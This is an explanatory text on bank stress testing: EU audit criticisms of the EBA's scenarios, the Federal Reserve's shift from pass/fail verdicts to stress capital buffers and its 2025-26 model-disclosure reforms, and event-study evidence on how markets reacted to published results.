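The Court objected to measuring a scenario's severity by how far growth falls below the forecast. Suppose forecasters expect one economy to grow by 6 percent and another by 1 percent. If the first shrinks by 2 percent and the second by 4, the first has missed its forecast by more, although its recession is half as deep. A similar problem arose in 2018, when more optimistic forecasts came in after the scenario was nearly finished, and applying the same shock to them made the recession milder.

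In 23 of the 28 member states, output fell by less in the adverse scenario than it had in the financial crisis and its aftermath. Unemployment in Greece, Spain and Cyprus went down even in that scenario. Sweden's output loss was more than twice Italy's. The test included no banks from the five countries where about a tenth or more of bank loans had gone bad.

The auditors traced these results to governance. National supervisors sit on the EBA's board, and national authorities helped write the scenario. Some asked for a harsher shock to their own economy and others for a gentler one. Late in the process, the EBA insisted that every economy shrink over the three years, which made the scenario harsher for 11 countries. The banks did the calculations, as they had in 2011, and the EBA had about seven staff for the exercise. It left the checking to the banks' supervisors and never used its power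 to demand special reviews or inspections.

In its reply, printed with the audit, the EBA said the differences between countries followed from the scenario's narrative. It said Sweden had further to fall because its property market was overheated. It also pointed out that EU unemployment ended higher than in any other test the auditors had compared, even if it rose by less. This is a fair point about Greece, where unemployment was already very high, but it does less to explain why a test meant to find weak banks should be easiest in the countries where banks were weakest.

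The EBA argued that choosing banks already known to be in trouble would miss dangers nobody had spotted. The ECB had tested most of the banks from the five omitted countries separately, but published bank-by-bank results only for Greece. The EBA also said that a single inspection could take more than 50 person-weeks.

The auditors and the EBA disagreed most sharply over false passes, although the 2018 test had no pass mark. The auditors noted that capital gaps had appeared at a few banks soon after earlier results, in normal economic conditions. The EBA replied that its test was meant to show which banks were weaker, and that the bank the auditors seemed to have in mind had lost more capital in the scenario than almost any other.

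The European Banking Authority (EBA) accepted the auditors' advice to tighten its control and add its own calculations, provided it received more staff. It only partly accepted the proposals to choose banks by risk and to use several scenarios, which it considered too burdensome. Til Schuermann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), agrees with the auditors on scenarios and suggests three to five. The EBA said in a press notice, *EBA welcomes publication by the European Court of Auditors of special report* (2019), that its draft rules for 2020 already required more openness about each bank's own capital requirement.

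### Harsher recessions, smaller losses of capital

The EBA addressed the complaint about severity by making later scenarios harsher. EU output fell by 2.7 percent over three years in the 2018 scenario, by 6.0 percent in 2023 and by 6.3 percent in 2025. The EBA also replaced some of the banks' own projections with central ones, for fee income in 2023 and for interest income in 2025, but it kept a single adverse scenario.

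| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 70 | 64 |
| Fall in EU output over three years | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Total losses | €496bn | €547bn |
| Capital ratio before the scenario | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Capital ratio after the scenario | 10.4% | 12.1% |

The 2025 test was slightly harsher than the 2023 test, measured by the fall in output and by losses. But the banks' combined ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 in 2023, mainly because higher interest rates had raised their income, which offset more of the losses.

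## The official record of replacing pass marks and publishing the models

The European Banking Authority (EBA) has published its stress test results without a pass mark since 2016, so no bank passed or failed the 2025 test. In 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced its pass-or-fail verdicts with an extra capital requirement that rises with each bank's projected losses. This gave banks much more reason to care how the supervisors' models worked, and in 2024 their trade groups sued the Federal Reserve to make it open the models to public comment.

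### From objections to buffers

From 2011, the Federal Reserve reviewed the capital plans of the largest banks every year. A plan listed the dividends and share buybacks the bank wanted to make, and the stress test showed whether the bank would still meet the pass marks after making them. If it would not, or if supervisors thought the bank planned its capital badly, the Federal Reserve could publicly object to the plan. The bank then generally could not increase its payouts until supervisors accepted a new plan.

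In March 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to five banks' capital plans. Only Zions, based in Utah, had fallen below a minimum capital ratio in the stress test. Citigroup and the other three had stayed above all the minimums, but supervisors objected to how they forecast losses and planned their capital, so investors could not assume that an objection meant a bank was short of capital.

A pass could also be misleading, because supervisors showed the banks their preliminary results, and a bank that had missed a hurdle could lower its planned payouts once before publication. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs both did this in 2014 and passed.

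The Federal Reserve stopped objecting to the quality of most banks' planning in 2019. A year later it replaced the numerical objection with the stress capital buffer, a requirement it calculates separately for each bank.

The EBA last used a pass mark in 2014. In 2016 it published each bank's capital ratio before and after the scenario and left the conclusions to the bank's supervisors, who use the result when they decide how much capital to ask for. The ECB sorts banks into four bands by how far their ratios fall, then picks a figure from the range for that band. It asks for this capital as guidance, so a bank that falls below it faces closer supervision instead of automatic limits on its dividends.

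### How a projected loss becomes a requirement

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposed rule, gives the formula:

Stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year of planned dividends

The formula expresses dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The buffer must be at least 2.5 percent, and a bank has to hold it on top of the 4.5 percent minimum. The largest banks also have a surcharge, which the examples here leave out.

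The invented Bank A again starts with a ratio of 10 percent, earns 1 during the scenario, and plans to pay dividends of 0.5.

| Scenario for Bank A | Fall in ratio | Buffer | Total requirement | Position at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses of 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% (the minimum) | 7.0% | 3.0 to spare |
| Loan losses of 4 | 3.0 | 3.5% | 8.0% | 2.0 to spare |
| Loan losses of 4 and a 25% write-down of bonds | 6.75 | 7.25% | 11.75% | 1.75 short |

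If Bank A falls short of its requirement, the share of recent profits it can pay out drops in steps. If the requirement were 8 percent and the bank's ratio were 7.5 percent, it could pay out up to 60 percent of those profits. The limit drops to 40 and then 20 percent as the ratio falls further, and with a ratio below about 5.4 percent the bank could pay out nothing.

In the 2026 results, First Citizens' ratio fell by 4.5 points, which under the formula would give it a total requirement of at least 9 percent. Synchrony's fell by 0.1 points, which would leave it with the minimum buffer unless it planned very large dividends.

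### What a verdict does better and what a grade does better

Everyone understands the consequence of a pass or fail on the day regulators publish it. The result also gives investors a single signal to coordinate on, so it can be enough information in models where investors fear that others will leave. A ratio of 6.7 percent is harder to coordinate on because some investors will think it safe and others won't.

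A hurdle also separates banks of almost equal strength. If it is set at 5 percent, a bank that ends at 4.9 percent fails and one that ends at 5.1 passes. Banks near the hurdle therefore have a strong incentive to bargain over small amounts, as critics said they did in 2009, and supervisors have an incentive to overlook small shortfalls. With a buffer, a projected loss that is 0.2 points larger raises the requirement by only 0.2 points.

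The extra information that investors are often said to get from grades comes from publishing the ratios, which a supervisor can do while also announcing a pass-or-fail verdict, as the Federal Reserve did for years. The stress capital buffer can even hide differences between banks, because it has a minimum of 2.5 percent. Two banks whose ratios fall by 0.5 and 2 points both get that minimum if neither pays dividends.

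Readers can also apply a pass mark of their own. In the 2016 European test, the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi ended with a capital ratio below zero, which was clearly a failure even without a verdict from the EBA. On the day of the results, the bank announced a plan to raise €5 billion. The loss of an official verdict matters more for banks with middling results, where readers disagree about how much capital is enough.

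### Why the banks sued

When supervisors used a hurdle, a half-point error in a model mattered only to banks near the hurdle, but with the buffer, the same error changes the requirement of every bank above the minimum. One percentage point of capital across the banks in the test is roughly $115 billion.

Bank trade groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sued the Federal Reserve in an Ohio federal court in December 2024. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it becomes binding. The groups argued that the stress-test models and scenarios now set binding requirements, so the public should be able to see and comment on them. Hintze (2026) reports that the groups also complained that the results were volatile and sometimes unjust.

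The Federal Reserve had announced a day earlier that it would propose more openness. Michelle Bowman, who became its vice chair for supervision in 2025, later said that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

### Gaming and lost lending

The usual argument for secrecy is that a bank that knows the model will choose assets that look safe in the model but are not. Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), accept that secrecy prevents some of this, but show that a bank that cannot tell whether a loan would pass may decide not to make it, even if the loan would be good for society.

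In an invented example, a bank can make 100 useful loans that each add 1 to the economy and 100 harmful loans that each take away 1. The bank knows which are which. The supervisor has only a model, which passes 80 of the useful loans and 20 of the harmful ones, and the bank has to drop any loan that fails.

If the supervisor publishes the model, the bank makes exactly the loans that will pass, and the economy gains 80 − 20 = 60. If the model is secret, the bank weighs its profit from a loan that passes against its loss from one that fails. A cautious bank, which would lose 15 times as much from failing as it gains from passing, lends only if a loan has at least a 94 percent chance of passing, so it makes no loans. A bold bank, which would lose only half as much as it gains, lends if the chance is at least one in three. It makes all the useful loans, of which 80 pass, and none of the harmful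 ones.

The supervisor can also make the secret test easier, so that 95 useful loans and 80 harmful ones would pass. The cautious bank now makes the useful loans, but the bold bank makes the harmful ones as well.

| Test | Gain with a cautious bank | Gain with a bold bank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and secret | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Easier and secret | 95 | 15 | 55 |
| Strict and published | 60 | 60 | 60 |

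A supervisor that knows the bank is cautious does better with the easier secret test than by publishing the model, and one that knows the bank is bold should keep the strict test secret. Publishing is best here only when the supervisor can't tell which bank it has, because publishing gives a result that doesn't depend on how much the bank fears failing. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that when the supervisor can also choose how hard the test is, secrecy is a mistake if the supervisor is uncertain enough about the banks' characteristics.

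It is hard to say which case describes the United States. The Federal Reserve collects detailed data from the banks, which reduces its uncertainty, but it applies the same test to credit-card lenders, custody banks and trading firms. The buffer probably weakens the argument for publishing, since a bank that gets an unpleasant surprise now has to hold some extra capital instead of facing a public objection. Secrecy should therefore deter less lending than it did before 2020.

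### What the Federal Reserve proposed to publish

The Federal Reserve had previously described the structure of its models and listed the variables that mattered most. On 24 October 2025 it released for comment the equations, variables and coefficients it planned to use, along with their limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It also proposed to invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. A change would be material if it moved any bank's ratio after the scenario by 0.2 points, or moved the banks' ratios by 0.1 points on average.

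Under the proposed calendar, the Federal Reserve would publish proposed scenarios around 15 October and finish them by 15 February. It would test the balance sheets that banks had on 30 September, three months earlier than before, so a bank could not change the assets being tested after reading the proposed scenario. But the proposal also set out how the Federal Reserve would choose the paths of seven more variables, including share prices, commercial property prices and government bond yields. A bank could use these guides to make a good guess at next year's scenario.

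*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the staff memo behind the proposals, lists the expected benefits. Academics and analysts could find mistakes in the models, banks would face fewer surprises and could plan their lending better, and investors could judge a bank's risks more accurately. The staff conceded that banks might all rely on the same model, and that the Federal Reserve might be slow to change its models while risks built up in areas where the models are lenient.

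The models' unintended volatility in 2025 and the wide gaps between banks' loss rates in 2026 somewhat support the argument about mistakes. An analyst with the equations could at least check whether the models treat similar loans alike, though the banks' detailed loan data remain private.

### Barr's dissent

Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, voted against the proposals and raised ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). The best known is that banks could game the published models. Suppose the published model projects a 5 percent loss on every company loan, while Bank A expects to lose 3 percent on loans to stable firms and 10 percent on loans to heavily indebted firms, which pay more interest. If Bank A moves 20 in lending from the stable firms to the indebted ones, its buffer stays the same,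 but it would lose another 1.4 in a recession. A less detailed model gives banks more opportunities of this kind, and Barr says the new models drop some detail, such as regional differences in mortgage losses.

He also expects banks to buy temporary hedges that reduce their losses in the test but that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. He fears that requirements will ratchet down, because banks will object to every feature of the models that raises their requirements and say nothing about features that understate their risks. Once the Federal Reserve has published a model, it cannot make that model secret again. He thought the Federal Reserve should have first asked whether disclosure was a good idea.

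Barr and the staff also disagree about how the changes affect capital. Barr says the new models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The staff expected the whole package to leave requirements about the same, because a new model of banks' revenue lowers projected ratios. Both could be right about the first year, but Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model uses the industry's own estimates of fee income and costs, and banks will have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

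Banks hold some capital above their requirements partly to guard against a surprising test result. The staff and Barr both expect publication to reduce this spare capital, but they disagree about whether that would be good. The staff expect better planning to let banks lend more, while Barr expects banks to be weaker in a crisis. A fall in spare capital would therefore not settle whether publication was wise.

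### The 2026 test and the final rules

The Federal Reserve ran the 2026 test mostly with its old models because the public had until 21 February to comment on the new ones. Bowman defended the 4 February decision to keep existing buffers until 2027, saying that waiting would let the Board correct any deficiencies the comments revealed (Federal Reserve, 2026). In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) dissented from both decisions. He wanted buffers that reflected the banks' current risks, and he said the Federal Reserve had made the model changes that softened the test but left out others that would have kept it realistic.

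The banks' combined ratio then fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform, Campbell (2026) reported in June in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. We would expect this if Barr's complaint is right, but stronger banks or a different list of banks would also produce it.

On 30 September the Board approved the final rules by six votes to one, with Barr against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules are largely as proposed in 2025. Each year, banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks instead of one, and the Federal Reserve will count the larger loss. This should make hedging for the test harder, because a hedge against one shock may lose money in the other.

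From 2028, the Federal Reserve will also average a bank's last two annual results when it sets the buffer. It estimates that the reforms together will cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing total requirements, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report. Averaging alone would halve the typical swing if results varied at random from year to year. But averaging also delays the response when a bank becomes riskier. If its projected fall in capital goes from 3 to 6 points, its buffer, ignoring dividends, rises only to 4.5 points in the first year. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that averaging makes requirements steadier without making banks less fragile.

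The trade groups told the court on 3 December that they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

Barr had instead suggested that the Fed stop using the test to set binding requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. Supervisors could then change scenarios and models quickly without a public consultation. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, takes a similar view in 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He would use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. The drawback is that a bank with a bad result would face no automatic consequence, and supervisors would have to be willing to act on it.

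### Evidence that would show who is right

If Barr is right about gaming, banks will move towards assets whose losses the published models understate. Researchers could test this by comparing the Federal Reserve's projected loss rates with those of the largest banks, which must also run their own stress tests. Lending should grow fastest where the Federal Reserve's figure is lowest relative to the bank's. A type of loan may also grow because customers want it, so researchers could use smaller banks outside the test as a comparison. Barr himself identifies a weakness in this method. If banks copy the Federal Reserve's models, the gap between the two sets of figures will close even as the risks grow.

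A bank that was window dressing would instead cut its risky assets around 30 September and rebuild them afterwards, adding and removing hedges on the same schedule. Supervisors could see this in the detailed data banks send them, but outsiders would see much less of it in quarterly accounts.

The ratchet is the easiest of Barr's claims to check, because the comments and the model changes will be public. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Bowman said two provisions of the final rules came from public comments. Anyone could track the changes that follow comments over several years and count how many raise requirements and how many lower them. If nearly all lower them, defenders of the process would need to show that the old models were too harsh.

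Bowman's side also makes testable claims. If publication improves the models, outsiders should find errors, including some that had made requirements too low, and projected losses should swing less for banks whose business has barely changed. If secrecy was holding back lending, banks should expand the kinds of loans whose treatment in the test was hardest to predict. The effects may be small in either direction, because outsiders could predict much of the results before the Federal Reserve published its equations.

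A drift by banks towards assets with low predicted losses would not be harmful if the models were right about those assets, and only a recession can test whether they are. When one comes, researchers will be able to put the actual path of unemployment and house prices into the published equations and compare predicted with actual losses for each type of loan.

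## Market reactions: did published results tell investors anything new?

Arguments about how much supervisors should publish assume that investors use what they read. Share prices show within a day or two whether a set of results changed investors' minds. Economists have studied these price reactions after most of the American and European tests since 2009, and they generally find that investors learned something, most clearly in 2009 and much less in later years. They agree less about what investors learned, including whether the news was about the banks or the government.

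### How an event study works

Researchers measure the reaction with an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would normally have had. They begin by estimating the share's usual relation to the market over a period before the announcement. This gives two numbers for each bank, α and β. β (beta) is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent, and α is its average daily drift. On any later day:

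Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over a window of days around the announcement. In this invented example, α is zero and β is 1.2.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the results | +2.0% | +2.4% | +5.0% | +2.6% |
| Day of the results | −1.0% | −1.2% | 0.0% | +1.2% |
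| Day after the results | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.8% | −0.4% |
| Total | | | | +3.4% |

A three-day abnormal return of 3.4 percent may be chance. If a bank's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day, it varies by about 2.6 points over three days, so 3.4 percent is unremarkable for one bank. An average of 3.4 percent across 18 banks would be much stronger evidence of a market reaction if the banks' shares moved independently, because chance would then shift the average by only about 0.6 points. But bank shares tend to move together. If the correlation between their abnormal returns is 0.5, chance shifts the average by about 1.9 points, and 3.4 percent falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is roughly twice that amount.

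The length of the window also matters, because a short window misses news that leaked earlier and a long one picks up news unrelated to the test. Most researchers use three days.

### When good and bad surprises cancel

Investors know the date of a stress test's results in advance, so share prices already reflect what they expect. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, point out that an average price change near zero can therefore mean either that no share moved much or that some rose a lot and others fell a lot.

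The earlier example of 40 banks shows why the average change in investors' confidence is a poor measure of how much a test reveals. Investors begin 60 percent sure that each bank is sound. Under the persuasive test, their confidence rises by 20 points for the 30 banks that pass and falls by 60 points for the ten that fail. The average change is zero, but the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, is 30 points. Under full disclosure, the average change is also zero, but the average size is 48 points. Under a test that passes every bank, both are zero. The average size therefore ranks the three tests by how informative they are, while the average change is the same for all three.

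Flannery and colleagues use the same idea on real prices. They ignore the sign of each bank's abnormal return and compare its size with the usual size for that bank over 120 earlier trading days. They also measure three other things:

- the number of shares traded, beyond what trading in the whole market would predict, because investors trade more when news changes their opinions
- the change in the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default, again ignoring the sign
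- the volatility that option prices imply, which should fall if the results settle some of investors' doubts

Comparing share price moves around the results with those on earlier days can mislead when the earlier days were abnormal. For the 2009 test, the earlier period ran from November 2008 to April 2009, when bank shares were swinging wildly. Tested banks' shares moved by an average of 9.5 percent around the results, which Flannery and colleagues could not reliably distinguish from the 6.5 percent that had become usual. When they used the months after the test as the normal period instead, the usual move was 2.7 percent and the reaction was clearly larger.

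### What investors learned in 2009

The best-known finding about the 2009 stress test is that investors already knew which banks were short of capital but not by how much. It comes from *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010), which studied 18 of the 19 tested companies, nine with capital gaps and nine without, and the next fifty largest listed banks. The paper estimated each share's usual behaviour from July 2006 to June 2007, before the crisis began, and measured abnormal returns relative to an index of financial shares.

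| Event in 2009 | Banks with gaps | Banks without gaps | Next fifty banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test announced, 9–11 February | −1.2% | −1.2% | −4.3% |
| Terms clarified, 23–25 February | +24.6% | +1.9% | −0.2% |
| Methods published, 23–27 April | −3.9% | +3.2% | −5.4% |
| Results published, 6–8 May | +12.8% | +3.1% | +2.5% |

The largest market reaction came more than two months before the results. In late February, the agencies said they presumed that banks would stay in private hands, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress he saw no reason to nationalise them, and the Treasury published the terms on which it would provide capital. Only banks that might need the capital had much to gain from this, and their shares rose by about a quarter. Nobody had yet announced which banks those were, so investors must have worked it out themselves.

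In May, the banks whose shares rose most were those that had just learned they were short of capital. Peristiani and colleagues explain that analysts had expected a total gap of $100–200 billion and the supervisors announced $75 billion. To test whether the size of each bank's gap mattered, they used the bank's abnormal return in late February as a stand-in for what investors had expected, reasoning that the banks that gained most then were those investors thought weakest. With that return held constant, each extra percentage point of gap relative to the bank's assets went with an abnormal return about 1.1 points lower in May.

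This is evidence of new information, but the effect is small. KeyCorp had the largest gap among the listed banks, 1.8 percent of assets, which implies a loss of about 2 points, while banks with gaps gained an average of nearly 13. The finding also depends on 18 observations and on the February stand-in. Without the stand-in, banks with larger gaps appear to have done slightly better, though the relation is too weak to distinguish from chance. The sample also leaves out GMAC, which had no listed shares and whose gap, 6.4 percent of assets, was by far the largest.

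Peristiani and colleagues also used credit default swaps to find out why the February news mattered. Shareholders would care about the terms on which the Treasury bought new shares, since these determined how much of the bank they would keep. Lenders would care more about nationalisation, if they feared losing part of their money in it. The cost of insuring the debt of banks with capital gaps fell by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to banks without gaps, so at least part of the relief was probably about nationalisation.

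Sahin, de Haan and Neretina (2020), in *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks*, are more sceptical about the May 2009 results. They measured returns against the whole American share market and corrected for the tendency of bank shares to move together. Tested banks' 21 percent gain in late February was statistically significant, but their 14 percent gain in May was not. They also found no clear effect of the February news on the cost of insuring bank debt, although they used insurance contracts with different terms.

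The choice of market index probably explains some of the difference. Banks without capital gaps gained 11 percent in May relative to the whole market but only 3 percent relative to other financial shares, so much of the gain came from a general rise in financial shares. Capital One, which needed no new capital, rose 43 percent by Sahin and colleagues' measure, while Morgan Stanley, which needed some, fell 4 percent.

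Sahin and colleagues also find that banks' average beta, initially about 1.8, rose by almost 1 after the government announced the test. This is a problem for any study that estimates beta before the crisis. Suppose a weak bank's beta was 1 in 2007 and 2 in 2009. On a day when the market rises by 8 percent, the bank's shares rise by 16 percent, and a model built on 2007 data shows an abnormal return of 8 percent even without any news about the bank. The weakest banks probably had the largest increases in beta, so part of their apparent gains in February and May may be an artefact of using outdated betas. Sahin and colleagues say that their results do not change when they use a different estimation period.

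Economists at the New York Federal Reserve concluded that the test had helped to end the panic. In the account of their study on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2011), that conclusion depends on the premise that the panic was "fundamentally about inadequate information". Event studies cannot establish that premise. If investors mainly feared that the government would take over the banks, the February promises would have calmed them without any figures.

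### The American tests after 2009

Flannery and colleagues studied nine dates on which the Federal Reserve published results between 2009 and 2015. Their sample started with 17 tested banks and ended with 23, and it also included 39 to 53 large untested banks. From 2013, the Federal Reserve published the banks' capital ratios about a week before it announced which dividend plans it would allow, so those years have two dates each. The table gives the tested banks' three-day abnormal returns, using the months after the 2009 test as the normal period.

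| Results published | Average return | Average size, ignoring sign | Usual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | +3.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| March 2011 | −2.2% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| March 2012 | +4.3% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| 7 March 2013 | +0.8% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 14 March 2013 | −0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 20 March 2014 | −0.4% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 26 March 2014 | −0.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 5 March 2015 | +2.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
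| 11 March 2015 | +1.6% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The average size of the reaction was larger than usual on all nine dates, and the difference was too large to be chance on seven of them. Trading volume was also unusually high on seven dates. The average return was positive on five dates and negative on four, roughly what one would expect if investors' forecasts were not consistently too gloomy or too hopeful.

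Gains at some banks offset losses at others most in 2009, in 2013 and on the first date in 2014, when the average return was much smaller than the average size of the returns. In 2012 the two figures were identical, which can happen only if every tested bank's shares rose relative to expectations. They were nearly identical in 2015. On those dates the results seem to have changed investors' opinion of the whole group while doing little to separate strong banks from weak ones. Shares of untested banks rose too in 2012, by 3 percent.

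Flannery and colleagues think that investors learned something about the banking industry from the results. Untested banks' shares moved more if they usually moved with those of the tested banks. They did not move more if the bank had over $30 billion in assets and might therefore soon have to take the test itself. This suggests that investors were reacting more to news about loans and losses than to news about regulation. Other banking news in the same three days could also explain the pattern, since banks that resemble the tested ones would react to that too.

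The other measures give weaker results. Except in 2009, the cost of insuring banks' debt moved no more than usual, perhaps because lenders thought a severe recession unlikely. The volatility implied by options fell on some dates and rose on others. Its largest fall, 21 percent, came in March 2011, a week after the Japanese earthquake, when markets were generally calming. It fell 18 percent at untested banks too, and the Federal Reserve published no results for individual banks that year.

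Others who studied the same tests are less sure that the later results mattered. Fernandes, Igan and Pinheiro conclude that the tests contain new information, especially when markets are in distress. They used a longer window and, as Flannery and colleagues report, found unusual trading volume only in 2009 and 2012 and no significant increase in the size of returns. A longer window includes more unrelated price movement, which makes a small reaction harder to detect, so the two sets of findings are compatible. Sahin and colleagues find that results after 2009 moved share prices only occasionally, but that banks' betas fell by about 0.2 after the results of 2009, 2013 and 2015. They take this as a sign that the tests made bank shares less risky. Bank shares were also recovering from a crisis in some of those years, and an estimate covering many weeks after an announcement cannot easily separate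 that recovery from the effect of the tests.

The verdict on an individual bank could still move its share price sharply. When the Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's capital plan in March 2014, the bank's abnormal return over three days was −4.6 percent. Citigroup had stayed above every minimum ratio, so investors were presumably reacting to the objection itself, which stopped the bank from raising its dividend.

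### News about dividends or news about strength

The Citigroup case shows that a bank's shares may move because investors now expect a different dividend, even if they have learned nothing about whether the bank would survive a crisis. *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021) separates the effects of these two kinds of news by using the two stages in which US regulators published results until 2019.

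The first-stage results assumed that each bank would keep its dividends at their recent level and buy back no shares, and the Federal Reserve took no action based on them. About a week later, it published results based on each bank's new plans for dividends and buybacks, and could then object to those plans. News about banks' strength therefore came mostly in the first stage, and news about permitted payouts in the second.

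Guerrieri and Modugno studied up to 25 American banks from 2013 to 2019. They compared each bank's share price at the close of trading, half an hour before the results usually came out, with its price at the next morning's opening. This overnight window leaves little room for other news, but they dropped the first-stage results of 2016 because the Brexit referendum result arrived the same night. They measured the first-stage surprise as the lowest capital ratio a bank reached in the test minus its lowest ratio in the previous year's test.

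| | Bank's share price overnight | Yearly cost of insuring its debt |
|---|---|---|
| First stage: lowest ratio one point higher | +0.22% | −0.4 basis points |
| Second stage: Federal Reserve objects to the plan | −2.1% | No clear change |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The fall in the cost of insuring the bank's debt is important because higher dividends alone should not have caused it. They help shareholders but leave less capital to protect lenders. Guerrieri and Modugno conclude that investors also took a good first-stage result as evidence that the bank was stronger. In the second stage, shareholders lost money and lenders hardly reacted, as one would expect from news about payouts.

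The effect on lenders is real but tiny. When a bank's lowest ratio rose by a full percentage point, insuring $10 million of its debt became about $400 a year cheaper. The estimate may be this small partly because surprise is measured as the change in results from the previous year. Investors can often predict results from public information about a bank's loans and profits, so that change includes things they already knew, which would make the estimated reaction smaller than the reaction to a true surprise.

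Under the stress capital buffer, a good result gives investors both kinds of news at once, so researchers can no longer separate them this way.

### Europe: the 2011 test and after

The 2011 European test is harder to judge from prices because the euro area's debt crisis was worsening at the same time. Petrella and Resti report that the European Banking Authority published about 3,400 figures for each of the 90 banks, which allowed them to study which figures investors used.

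Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as Information Producers*, considered two ways the published results might have been useful. Investors might have valued the detailed facts about each bank's existing loans and bonds, and they might also have valued the simulation of how each bank would fare in a recession. Bianchi explains in *The Reasons Why the 2011 Stress Tests Did Work* that if investors use only the facts, supervisors could publish those and keep the simulated results private.

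Petrella and Resti studied 96 banks, some of them outside the test. Abnormal returns differed strikingly between the banks that came through the test and those it left out, and returns were related to both kinds of information. Investors had not been able to predict the results, and they responded to measures of how vulnerable each bank was in the scenario, including its exposure to a loss of funding. The paper concludes that the test was informative.

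Petrella and Resti found that a bank's holdings of government debt were related to its share-price reaction when considered alone, but not significantly once they accounted for the other measures. This is surprising because much of the dispute over the test concerned government bonds. Investors had already seen similar bond figures in 2010, so the 2011 figures may have contained little news. Banks with many weak government bonds were also likely to do badly in the scenario, and the two influences are hard to separate with fewer than a hundred banks.

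*Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* lists Petrella and Resti among those who found only a minor effect on share prices, but reports that Atif Ellahie's study of the 2010 and 2011 tests found significant effects. Ellahie examined the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, which dealers widen when they fear trading with somebody better informed. Sahin and colleagues report that this gap narrowed after the results came out, so the test seems to have reduced insiders' advantage.

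The later European results are also mixed. Georgescu and three colleagues at the ECB found that the 2014 assessment and the 2016 test both revealed information that moved prices, most strongly for the banks that did worst. Sahin and colleagues report that others disagree about 2014, including one group that found the assessment added little to public information. It also found that shares of almost all the banks fell anyway, and attributed this to investors realising that the ECB would be a stricter supervisor than the national authorities. Such a fall would appear in an event study as a reaction to the results, although it would not show which banks were weak.

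### How a test can inform investors and still frighten them

According to Petrella and Resti, the 2011 test gave investors new information. European bank shares fell sharply over roughly the next six months, according to Ong and Pazarbasioglu's figures. These findings are compatible because a test can inform investors about the differences between banks while making them more worried about every bank.

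Suppose investors value ten banks at 100 each. After the results, they mark the five stronger banks down to 95 and the five weaker ones down to 75. A researcher would find a close relation between the results and the returns and would rightly call the test informative, even though bank shares as a whole had lost 15 percent.

Ellahie's evidence fits this account. According to Flannery and colleagues, he found that the 2011 results helped investors tell strong banks from weak ones but increased uncertainty more broadly. Researchers who followed the tested banks through six official announcements that year found that abnormal returns reversed over the period, and that the rise just after the results came entirely from the Irish banks. Those banks had new capital and the support of a rescue programme, while the others depended on governments whose own credit was in doubt.

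In the United States in 2009, banks with capital gaps gained the most, because investors learned at about the same time that the gaps were affordable and that the government would fill them. European investors who learned in July 2011 that a bank was weak had no such assurance in most countries. Models of public money would predict this difference, but the three-day reaction in the United States and the six-month fall in Europe measure different things. Much of the European fall probably came from the debt crisis, and some of it would have happened without a test.

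### What price reactions cannot show

A test may have been useful even if markets did not react to its results. By July 2011, investors had already seen European banks raise capital in preparation for the test, so the results may have told them little new. Event studies also cover only banks with traded shares or debt, which excludes many of the savings banks and regional banks that caused trouble in Europe.

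A strong market reaction does not prove that disclosure benefited society. In models where banks insure each other, publishing results lets strong banks sell their assets for more but leaves weak banks exposed, and both the gains and the losses show up as price reactions to new information. The rise in American bank shares in February 2009 may also have been partly a transfer from taxpayers, since it reflected a promise that they would supply capital without taking over the banks.

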